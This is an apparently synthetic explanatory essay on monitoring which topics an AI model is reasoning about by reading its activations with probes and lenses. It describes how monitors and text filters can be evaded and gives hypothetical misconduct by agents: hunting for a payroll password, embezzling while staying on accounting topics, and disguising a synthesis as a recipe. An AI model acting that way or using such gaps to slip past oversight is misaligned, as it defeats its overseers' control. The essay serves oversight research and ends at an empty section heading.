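# Understanding what topics and domains an AI system is reasoning about, and why this supports oversight

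## The proposal to monitor what an AI system is working on

Monitoring what an AI system is working on means using signals inside the system, as well as its output, to identify which subjects and skills it is currently using. This is a more modest aim than explaining how the system reaches its answers. Someone watching a chemist through a laboratory window may be able to tell that the work is chemistry without following any step of the synthesis.

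The systems in question are mostly large language models, neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) suggested that overseers could work around part of this gap, because someone who cannot follow a system's computation may still be able to see what it is about.

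### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to the vector at every position in the text and adds it to that vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Its activations across all the layers make up the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

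A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that at the last word of "The Colosseum is in the city of" the model can use what earlier layers have computed about "Colosseum". It can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and A(ℓ) and M(ℓ) are the contributions of that layer's attention and MLP, then

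h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

and, after substituting the same formula for each earlier layer,

h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where h(0) is the vector the token started with. Barez and colleagues count this additive structure among the reasons why transformers, the family of networks behind today's AI assistants, lend themselves to analysis. An activation at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far, and a researcher can examine the contributions one by one.

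After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in one line:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

Here L is the number of layers, LN rescales the vector, W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks a token using these probabilities ("Rome", in the example), appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

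Whoever runs the model can copy all the intermediate vectors, which are ordinary numbers in a computer's memory. A model with 80 layers computes 80,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, but they do carry recognisable content. Halfway through the computation, Lincroft and colleagues applied the step that normally converts the final vector into token scores. At layer 20, at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the highest-scoring token was "France", with "Paris" in third place. They then copied that activation into the same layer while the model processed the sentence about the Colosseum, and the model completed the sentence with "Paris". Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention, and use it to test whether the model uses what an activation contains.

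### Chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It can run to many pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports particular gains in mathematics, coding and science for systems that generate such intermediate steps. These steps help because the model produces them token by token, like any other text, and each new token joins the input, so later runs of the model can build on the results of earlier ones.

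A working model therefore leaves two records. One is the text, which includes the prompt, the chain of thought, the answer and any commands the model issues as an agent (a system that acts in the world with limited human involvement). The other is the activations behind every token of that text. People can read the text directly, but the activations contain far more data, and much of the computation in them never appears in words.

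### What oversight involves

Oversight begins before a system goes into use, when the people responsible for it decide what work it may do (its sanctioned task). A company might, for example, authorise an agent to reconcile its invoices, with read access to the accounts and permission to draft emails to suppliers. Once the agent is running, its overseers need to notice if it does something else and be able to stop it, or at least reconstruct what happened. No one can read everything a busy system writes, so overseers rely for much of the watching on monitors, which are systems that follow a model as it works and raise alarms. A person or another AI system then investigates and may halt the work or withdraw a permission.

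The simplest monitors use only the text. Barez and colleagues describe filters that block prompts resembling a request for bomb-making instructions, and others that check the reply for suspicious phrases. The techniques range from matching fixed patterns to using another language model to classify the text. Sophisticated filters are harder to evade than simple ones, but they use more computing power and slow the system down. None of these filters changes what the underlying model can do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

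Agents make the problem harder because they act on their own, which leaves people less time to step in before a mistake does damage. Overseers also cannot rely entirely on tests before release, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Developers have responded by combining safeguards across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of one does less harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Monitoring what a model is working on would add another safeguard, using the model's activations, which text filters do not examine.

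### Drexler's footprints

Drexler published his report weeks before OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early large language model, and he did not have such models in mind. He argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, and instead described it as a growing collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task. Under either picture, deep learning produces opaque networks, a problem the report addresses in Chapter 9. Drexler thought it unwise to plan on these networks becoming transparent.

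Drexler argued that people can know the scope of a system's information and skills, including some of what it lacks, without knowing how the system represents them. Information that never enters a system, in training or in use, cannot appear in its output unless the system can infer it, and inference has limits. No system could, for example, work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limits of a system's skills are also inexact, but Drexler expected skills far from its task to be "reliably absent", such as theorem-proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translation system. He reasoned that every skill takes up model capacity, training time and computation, so developers who optimise a system for one job will tend to remove whatever the job does not need.

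The chapter suggests that an overseer who wants to know whether a network's opaque representation contains a certain kind of information can train a second network to extract it. For example, if the representation supports an image-recognition task, it must contain image information, and if it does not, it probably contains none. Drexler restricted this to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped the system to conceal its contents.

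He then proposed what he called a kind of "mind reading". Solving a large problem involves solving many smaller ones. If each type of subtask has a place in a semantic space, where similar things lie close together, then a high-level task will engage some regions but not others. The pattern of engaged regions is the task's footprint, and different tasks leave different footprints. An observer who can see which regions are active can tell what the work is about without knowing how the system represents or performs each subtask.

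A later chapter sketches what such a space might look like. Deep learning systems already represent images, sentences, molecules and shop products as vectors. A common measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity, their inner product after both are rescaled to length one. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space will almost always score near zero, so a clearly positive score means they are relatively close. Drexler imagined positioning tasks by the nature of the work (vision, planning, language), by domain, and by narrower specifications within the domain, such as whether a scene is urban or Martian. He was more confident in the idea as a way of thinking about broad capabilities, which needs only a loose notion of "space", than as a working mechanism, which needs vectors that sort tasks in this way. He granted that the latter called for closer examination.

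His example is a system that organises food production. Nobody would be surprised if it consulted services for preparing and delivering food, but if it consulted services for synthesising neurotoxins for delivery in food, that might trigger a warning. The observer needs only a record of what the system has consulted and some notion of what organising food production normally takes, not knowledge of toxicology or insight into how the system plans.

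Drexler thought that overseers could use the task space to monitor a system and to restrict it by closing off certain regions. He also thought that engineers would find the same readings useful for ordinary debugging. He expected that the AI community would have to decide from experience which control measures to apply and how heavily, and he did not claim that any of those he listed would be necessary or sufficient.

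### What general-purpose models changed

Instead of building the collection of services Drexler described, developers now train one large model on a broad range of data and adapt it to particular jobs with a little further training or just instructions in the prompt. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after the report (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), attributes this shift to cost. Training a new model for every task may be reasonable while training budgets are tiny, but it is extremely wasteful once adequate performance takes 10^25 arithmetic operations, because a developer can pay for the general training once and reuse it everywhere. General intelligence, which the 2019 report ascribed to the whole collection of services, has since become a property of individual models.

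Drexler conceded part of this in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models showed that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepted that this breadth significantly, though not decisively, undercut his case against building general capabilities into a single agent. On chapter 9, he wrote only that current applications of language models were consistent with it. That claim seems fair for the footprint idea, but it is hard to reconcile with the expectation that off-task skills will be missing, since the model that a law firm uses to translate contracts can usually also write software and explain organic chemistry.

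Drexler had earlier allowed for systems that perform a bounded task with far more knowledge than it seems to require. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described a translation system with knowledge of everything about the world, including chemistry in case the book is about chemistry, that only turns one string of characters into another.

Developers can keep a model from learning some capabilities by filtering its training data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on biological threats. The models remained resistant even after 10,000 steps of malicious further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat material. But filtering is costly, and a model with internet access can look up what it never learned. Filtering also narrows what a model can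 do, and much of the value of these models comes from their breadth. Training a finished model to behave safely is no substitute, since it often suppresses a capability without removing it.

An overseer can therefore learn very little about a model's current task from what the model is able to do. A law firm's model retains its knowledge of chemistry while it reviews contracts, but which competencies are active changes from moment to moment. In a system assembled from separate services, ordinary software can log a request to a neurotoxin-synthesis service. An agent's calls to outside tools still leave such a log, but a single model makes no such requests internally, so an overseer has to infer from its activations whether the current computation concerns neurotoxins.

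### The argument in five premises

The case for monitoring what an AI system is working on rests on five premises when it is adapted to general-purpose models. In these premises, a topic is what a stretch of reasoning is about, such as invoices or nerve agents, and a skill is an operation that applies across many subjects, such as addition or translation.

1. Different tasks engage different topics and skills.
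2. An overseer can read these topics and skills from the internal computation without understanding how the computation works.
3. The reading tells the overseer something that the text does not, or tells it sooner or more cheaply.
4. Unsanctioned work usually engages topics or skills that the sanctioned task does not need.
5. An overseer can separate sanctioned from unsanctioned work with a tolerable number of false alarms.

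If all five claims hold, internal readings help an overseer tell whether a system is doing the work people gave it. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, a method might identify topics perfectly but add nothing to what the log already shows, or it might add a good deal but raise more alarms than its users can review.

The agent that reconciles invoices should draw on accounting, arithmetic and business correspondence. It might at some point begin to look for the password to the payroll server. The argument holds only if this search draws on something that reconciliation does not, such as computer security, and the difference shows up in the activations in a form that some instrument can detect. That instrument might be a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. This is close to Drexler's proposal to use a second network to extract information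 from the first.

Reading an agent's activations is worthwhile when its text omits what it is working on, reveals a change late or takes a lot of work to check. If the agent writes in its chain of thought that it is going to look for passwords, anyone with the log can find that out without the activations. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one student found a small example of computation that never reached the output. The student was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the sequence "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw firm conclusions about the model from this, and a single prompt does not support any.

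The argument also depends on misconduct usually involving different topics from the assigned work. An agent that embezzled money while reconciling invoices would need accounting for both, so the topics it reasoned about might hardly change. Legitimate work must also stay fairly close to its expected topics. Some invoices come from pesticide manufacturers and locksmiths, so an honest agent may have good reason to think briefly about poisons or locks. Across a million legitimate tasks a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on who or what has to investigate each one, and on how much harm a missed case could do.

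## What counts as a topic, a domain, a skill and a task

When an invoice-processing agent pauses over a pesticide manufacturer's bill, one observer might say it is thinking about pesticides, another about chemistry, and a third still about invoices. They may agree on everything happening inside the model and differ only in what they count as a topic. The premise that different tasks engage different topics and skills is therefore hard to assess until "task", "topic" and "skill" are defined.

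A topic can be as narrow as one supplier's overdue invoices. It usually belongs to a domain, such as accounting or chemistry. A domain is a body of knowledge that covers many topics and includes the facts, concepts and methods that people in the field learn together. Skills carry over from one domain to another. A task is a piece of work with a goal, so describing a task means stating what would count as finishing it.

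Varying the example shows the difference. If the agent adds up rainfall records instead of invoices, the skill stays the same while the topic and domain change. If it translates the invoices into German instead of adding them up, the topic stays the same and the skill changes. If it adds up the same invoices to find out which supplier would be easiest to defraud, only the task changes. Some cases are a matter of convention. Double-entry bookkeeping is an operation but has little use outside accounting, so it seems better to count it as part of that domain than as a skill.

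### Subject matter as a question

Of the four notions, topic is the one philosophers have defined most carefully, under the name of subject matter. The best-known account is David Lewis's, in *Relevant Implication* (1988). Lewis started from the idea that two possible worlds (complete ways things could be) can be exactly alike in one respect and differ in others. For example, two worlds are alike with respect to the 17th century if their 17th centuries are exact duplicates, whatever happened afterwards. Grouping together the worlds that are alike in a given respect sorts all possible worlds, and Lewis identified the subject matter with that sorting. A subject matter often corresponds to a question. Plebani and Spolaore's *Subject Matter* (2020) explains that the number of stars is the sorting that puts two worlds together when "How many stars are there?" has the same answer in both.

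Suppose a company has three invoices, A, B and C, and each is either overdue or not. That makes eight possibilities, which different questions sort differently:

| Question | Number of groups | Possibilities in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Is any invoice overdue? | 2 | 1, 7 |
| How many invoices are overdue? | 4 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| Which invoices are overdue? | 8 | 1 each |

One subject matter contains another if any two worlds that agree on the first also agree on the second. For example, "which invoices are overdue" contains "how many invoices are overdue", because two worlds with the same overdue invoices must have the same number of them. The second does not contain the first, because two worlds can each have one overdue invoice but not the same one. The larger subject matter draws finer distinctions. In *Things qua truthmakers*, Lewis (2003) gives the example of styrofoam, which is part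 of the subject matter plastic because two worlds exactly alike in their plastic must be alike in their styrofoam.

A statement is entirely about a subject matter if it has the same truth value in any two possible worlds that agree on that subject matter. "Two invoices are overdue" is entirely about how many are overdue, but "Invoice A is overdue" is not. Many statements mix subject matters. In *Statements Partly About Observation*, also from 1988, Lewis described science as partly about what we can observe and partly about its hidden causes, and doubted that anyone could credibly split it into two. A monitor is likely to encounter similar passages that belong to two topics and can't be cleanly divided between them.

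Containment also limits what an overseer can infer from a reading. *Theories of Aboutness* (Hawke, 2017) uses the example of the claim that it is illegal to drive over 65 miles per hour on the highway. This claim is entirely about the law, and copyright is part of the law, but the claim is not about copyright. Similarly, an overseer who learns that a model is working on law has not learned whether it is working on copyright.

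Lewis's definition does not single out one topic for each sentence. Plebani and Spolaore point out that "Fiona is happy" can answer "Who is happy?" or "How is Fiona?", and they use emphasis and the question under discussion to decide which question it answers. "Invoice A is overdue" might belong to a survey of late payments or to an inquiry into invoice A, and someone who reads it out of context may be unable to tell which.

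In Lewis's scheme, the closest thing to a sentence's own subject matter is the division of possible worlds into those where the sentence is true and those where it is false. Hawke objects that this is too coarse. A two-group division contains only one smaller division, the trivial one that puts every world together, so "Jane is a lawyer and John is a lawyer" would not even be partly about Jane's profession. Stephen Yablo's book *Aboutness* (2014) divides worlds more finely, by the different ways a sentence can be true or false. On Hawke's reconstruction, "Invoice A or invoice B is overdue" has two minimal ways of being true (A is late, or B is late) and one way of being false (neither is late). The ways of being true can overlap, since both invoices may be late. In a review of *Aboutness*, Morton (2014) summarises the resulting idea of containment by saying that one claim is part of another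 when the reasons that settle its truth are among those that settle the other's. Morton also notes that Yablo left the theory of these reasons, or truth-makers, unfinished.

Mathematics is a harder case for Lewis's definition. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so no two worlds differ in number theory or topology, and under the definition the two fields are the same subject matter. Lewis called this the librarian problem, because librarians shelve the two separately, and conceded in 2003 that the account "does not apply usefully" to mathematics or philosophy. This is a large gap for anyone monitoring a model that works mostly on proofs.

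Defining topics by vocabulary avoids this particular collapse. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) discusses a definition on which a formula's topic is the smallest vocabulary that can express a logically equivalent formula, and proves that every first-order formula has exactly one such vocabulary. Under this definition, a statement about primes and a statement about open sets can have different topics, and a statement's topic excludes words it doesn't need. For example, "Invoice A is overdue, and it is raining or it is not" is equivalent to "Invoice A is overdue", so its topic does not include rain.

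### Topics as patterns of words

Nobody can run Lewis's definition on a million documents. Topic modelling works at that scale because it replaces questions with word counts. Its classic method is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. *Text Modeling using Unsupervised Topic Models and Concept Hierarchies* (2008) compares a topic to a die with one side for every word in the vocabulary. To produce a word, one picks a topic according to the document's mixture and throws that topic's die. The probability of word w in document d is then

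p(w | d) = Σ p(w | z) · p(z | d)

where the sum runs over all topics z. Suppose a letter is 70% accounts and 30% shipping, and "overdue" has probability 0.02 under accounts and 0.005 under shipping. Its probability in the letter is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0155. In practice the calculation runs backwards. The algorithm receives only the documents and searches for topics and mixtures that would make their words likely. An analyst usually sets the number of topics beforehand, and afterwards looks at each topic's most probable words and gives it a name.

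Methods of this type ignore the order of words in a document, an assumption that *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (LDA) states explicitly. They therefore can't distinguish "The supplier owes the customer" from "The customer owes the supplier." For Hawke, such pairs can differ in topic, since "Joe bit Rex" is relevant to a conversation about men who have bitten animals and "Rex bit Joe" is not. The topics these methods find also depend on the collection. In an archive that contains only invoices, LDA is unlikely to find an "invoices" topic and more likely to separate suppliers or products.

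A recurring pattern of words may reflect an author's style rather than a subject. In *Topic models do not model topics*, Shadrova criticises researchers in the social sciences and digital humanities for building arguments on such patterns without working out how they relate to linguistic concepts. *Beyond standardization*, a review of 789 studies that used topic modelling, found no standard way of checking the results and no sign that the field was converging on one.

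A monitor more often works from a fixed list. Its designers choose labels such as "finance", "chemistry" and "computer security", attach them to example texts and train a classifier to reproduce their choices. *Scope of physics-based simulation artefacts* (2024) contrasts labels, which are annotations that someone adds to a statement, with subject matter, which for Yablo is a component of the statement's meaning. If the annotators marked pesticide invoices as chemistry, the monitor will learn to do the same. The list also has no place for subjects that its designers did not think of, and a classifier that has to choose one label will file them under whichever seems closest. A bare list also does not record overlaps between subjects, such as toxicology and medicine.

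### Four hard cases

Consider a question about how much of a common painkiller damages the liver and how soon the symptoms appear. An emergency doctor might ask it to treat a patient, and a poisoner might ask it to plan a murder. The two are asking the same question, so by Lewis's definition they have the same topic, and the words and labels match as well. Only the task differs. No improvement in reading topics will separate the two requests if this question is all there is to read. The surrounding work may help, since treatment is likely to lead on to antidotes and murder to concealment, but a careful poisoner could ask about antidotes too. (What the model intends to do with a topic is a separate matter from what the topic is.)

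Disguised text poses a different problem. Suppose someone describes a chemical synthesis as a recipe, with "flour" and "sugar" standing for two reagents and "the oven" for a reactor. LDA would classify the text as cooking because it uses cooking words. The smallest-vocabulary definition gives the same result unless one adds the code as a premise. On the question-based account, the topic depends on what the words stand for. If "flour" means a reagent, the question is how a reaction will go, and the topic is chemistry. That seems right, but reaching that answer requires knowing the code. An ordinary recipe can also involve real chemistry, for instance when baking soda reacts with buttermilk, so a monitor that reported both subjects would not have shown that the text was disguised.

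In mathematics, a question and the method used to answer it can come from different fields. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In 1955 Hillel Furstenberg proved it again using topology, by defining which sets of whole numbers count as "open". The question belongs to number theory, while much of the proof's vocabulary belongs to topology. With a single label, one of these would be lost. Recording the domains of the question and the method separately is more informative, especially for an overseer who wants to know what knowledge a system is drawing on. This also applies outside mathematics. An agent authorised to work on payroll might use statistics to answer a payroll question, and this need not surprise the people who authorised it.

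The last case is a reply that changes subject. Suppose a 500-token reply to a supplier spends 300 tokens on payment terms, 150 on a late shipment and 50 on the password to the supplier's ordering system. A monitor that gives the reply one label will probably choose payment terms. LDA, if it had learned these three topics, might report a mixture of roughly 60%, 30% and 10%. Philosophical logicians combine topics differently. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) uses an operation called fusion, written ⊕, for which a ⊕ a = a and a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a. The fusion of the reply's topics includes passwords, however briefly they came up, but it does not record how much space each topic took or which came first. An overseer may need to know which topics came up, how much space each took and in what order. For example, a mention of passwords that follows a supplier's complaint about failed logins looks different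 from an unprompted one, and a monitor has to read the reply in pieces and keep them in order to see the difference.

### Granularity

How finely a monitor divides subjects determines what it can detect. Planning a vaccination schedule and making a pathogen more dangerous are both biology. Even a monitor that makes no mistakes will give both the same reading if its only relevant label is "biology", so any alarm that depends only on that reading must go off for both or for neither. To tell them apart, the designers would need another label or another source of information, since more training data would not help.

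Finer labels leave fewer examples of each topic. If annotators assign each of 10,000 texts to one of 10 topics, each topic has 1,000 examples on average. With 2,000 topics the average falls to five, and since texts are unevenly spread, many topics will have none. Dangerous subjects are likely to be among the rare ones, because few people write about them openly. Sparse data also makes the monitor hard to evaluate, because with five test examples of a topic, one missed case lowers the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

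The labels need not all be equally specific. A designer can distinguish several kinds of work on pathogens and leave all of literature under one heading. Because narrow labels sit inside broader ones, software can merge readings of "vaccine scheduling" and "pathogen enhancement" into "biology" when a report needs less detail, but nobody can recover the finer distinction from the broad label alone. This approach relies on designers knowing in advance which distinctions matter, so it will not help with a danger inside a category they left broad because it seemed harmless.

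### Footprints as sets

Granularity also affects whether the first premise is true. If the labels are as coarse as "text" and "numbers", nearly all office work engages the same topics and the premise is false. The premise becomes true but useless when labels are so fine that none ever applies twice, because every task then engages different topics and a monitor couldn't use one task to predict anything about the next. The premise is worth testing only with labels that apply to more than one task but not to all of them.

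At those levels, one task draws on several topics and skills, and each topic or skill serves many tasks. Reconciling accounts might involve supplier invoices, payment terms, addition and letter-writing, while preparing a tax return might involve supplier invoices, tax rules, addition and form-filling. An overseer who saw only "invoices" or "addition" could not tell which of the two tasks was under way. The footprint that Drexler had in mind therefore has to be a set of topics and skills.

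Sets do not always distinguish tasks either. The doctor's question and the poisoner's can engage the same set, and a single task can engage different sets on different occasions. So the first premise holds only as a claim about what tasks usually engage. An overseer who relies on it has to compare the whole set with the range of sets that the assigned work normally produces.

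## What it means for a model to be reasoning about something

The claim that a task "engages" a topic is ambiguous. Saying that the invoice agent is reasoning about pesticides could mean that the model's activations contain information about pesticides (the topic is encoded), that this information affects what the model does next (it is used), or that the model could put it into words (it is reportable).

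These claims need different evidence. A researcher who can extract a topic from the activations has shown that the model encodes it. To show that the model uses it, the researcher has to change the encoded information and check that the model's behaviour changes to match. A topic is reportable if the activations would lead the model to name it in the right circumstances, such as when someone asks.

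A model must encode information to use or report it, but it can encode or report information without using it. Models encode a good deal that makes no difference to the task at hand, and they use some properties of a text that they can't report. An overseer mostly wants to know what a model is using, but the easiest methods detect what it encodes or can report. The second premise, that an overseer can read topics and skills from the internal computation, therefore depends on how closely what a model encodes or can report matches what it uses.

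### Linear probes

The usual test of whether activations encode something is a linear probe. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016, when they trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. To build a probe for chemistry, a researcher collects activations from texts that annotators have labelled as chemistry or not chemistry, and fits a vector w and a number b so that the formula

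p(chemistry | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

gives high probabilities for the chemistry texts and low ones for the rest. Here h is the activation, w · h is a weighted sum of its entries, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. If the probe also works on texts that were not in its training set, the activations carry information about chemistry that a weighted sum can extract.

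Drexler suggested training a second network to extract the information. This test is more permissive, and it proves less as the second network becomes more capable. A network that can add will extract the sum, 21, from activations that encode only 17 and 4, so its success doesn't show that the model added them. Similarly, first-layer activations encode little more than the identity of each token, but a capable classifier that read all of them could still tell a chemistry paper from a contract, much as an ordinary text filter does. Linear probes reduce this problem because they can do very little computation of their own.

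### Why decoding is not enough

Even a linear probe can succeed by memorising its training data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task keeps the inputs of the real task but replaces the labels with random ones. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised which tag goes with each word.

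Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while another scores 95% and 60%. The second is better evidence about the model, because the first did nearly as well on meaningless labels. The same check would be useful for topic probes. A probe for "pesticides" trained on a few hundred invoices may have memorised only the names of six suppliers, in which case it would probably do about as well if someone shuffled the labels among the suppliers.

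A probe can pass this check and still pick up information that the model ignores. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein make this argument about brain imaging in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). Neuroscientists often train classifiers on patterns of brain activity and, when a classifier succeeds, conclude that the brain represents whatever the classifier detected. The paper calls this inference the decoder's dictum and rejects it, because a classifier can exploit any regularity in the recorded pattern, including ones that the rest of the brain never uses.

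The objection also applies to language models, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) accept in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A probe may recover information that a model encodes but does not use. The likely result for a monitor is false alarms. For example, an agent that has just read a pesticide maker's name probably encodes something about pesticides at that point, even if it then only adds up the bill.

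### Interventions

Evidence of use comes from interventions. Copying the Eiffel Tower activation into a sentence about the Colosseum, as in the experiment described earlier, replaced everything the activation contained. A more precise intervention changes only one direction. If v is a vector of length one that stands for a topic, a researcher can ablate the topic, meaning remove it, by subtracting the activation's component along v:

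h′ = h − (v · h)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). The researcher can also add a multiple of v, which strengthens the topic and is known as steering, or swap two topics. To swap spider for ant, one writes the activation as

h = a · v(spider) + b · v(ant) + r

where r is the part perpendicular to both vectors, and then exchanges a and b. Everything in r stays as it was.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, compares a representation that plays no part in the computation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game but can be edited without changing the play. Swapping one representation for another is a particularly informative test because the specific new answer can be predicted. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from saying that a spider has eight legs, but few would make it say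 six.

Null results are harder to interpret. If ablating a topic changes nothing, the model may not be using the topic, the researcher may have the wrong direction, or another copy of the topic's representation may remain elsewhere in the model. Neel Nanda (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, expects errors in the estimated direction to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept, and steering with one also adds its error to the activation. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the commentary at Anthropic's invitation.

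The position at which a topic is read also matters. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes an experiment in which the model had to infer a city's state or country from a prompt that named the city. Researchers could read the state or country both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often than swapping it at the end. Reading a topic at some position therefore does not establish that the model uses it there. A monitor cannot check this by intervening on every token, because that would disrupt the model's work. Researchers can instead use interventions beforehand to learn which readings to trust.

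### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A model may answer incorrectly when asked what it can report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had done so. Asking also makes the model compute something new. Lenses avoid both problems by translating an activation directly into words.

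The simplest of them, the logit lens, is the method that turned up "France" at the word "Tower" in the first section. It applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · LN(h(ℓ)))

The method assumes that an intermediate layer already stores each concept along the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the readouts are unreliable in early layers and biased towards some tokens, and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

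The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for how representations change between layers. It measures how a very small change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final-layer vector at the same position and every later one. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the activation.

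A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with whatever the concept happens to be doing in that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

Suppose a push in some direction raises the score for "orange" by 0.3 in a text about fruit, by 0.2 in one about paint and by 0.1 in one about telephone companies. The average effect is 0.2, so the direction counts as disposing the model to say "orange". If the push raised the score in some texts and lowered it in others, the effects would largely cancel.

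The averaging needs to be done only once per model, and it produces one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by the matrix for its layer and then applies the usual final step:

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · LN(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

Sorting the resulting scores gives a list of words that the activation, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to say now or later. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and that the token's score is the inner product of that direction with the activation, apart from a rescaling common to all tokens. Each direction, or lens vector, therefore works much like a linear probe but doesn't have to be trained on labelled examples.

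Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses with a third, the tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer that predicts the model's eventual output. One prompt required the model to identify Mars from a description and then give its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", starting in the early-middle layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but uninterpretable fragments before that, and the tuned lens mostly skipped ahead to "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of the steps than either other lens, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets.

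### Fruit and arithmetic during a copying task

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens shows content missing from the output. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, then read the activations at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. Other intermediate layers gave words such as "fruit", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the side task in general terms. In the last few layers, the readout changed to "edly", the next token to be written.

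They then told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The copied text contained no trace of the calculation. Over many such trials, the target concept hardly ever appeared when the model had no instruction about it, but appeared in a substantial fraction of trials when the model was told to think about it.

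The arithmetic result is more impressive for topic reading than the citrus result. The prompt had named citrus fruits, and Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. So when a monitor reports "fruit", the model may have only read the concept rather than be working on it. But neither nine nor seven was in the prompt, so the model must have computed them. The words "arithmetic" and "math" also correctly described the kind of work the model was doing while its visible output was about a painting.

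### Inside and outside the workspace

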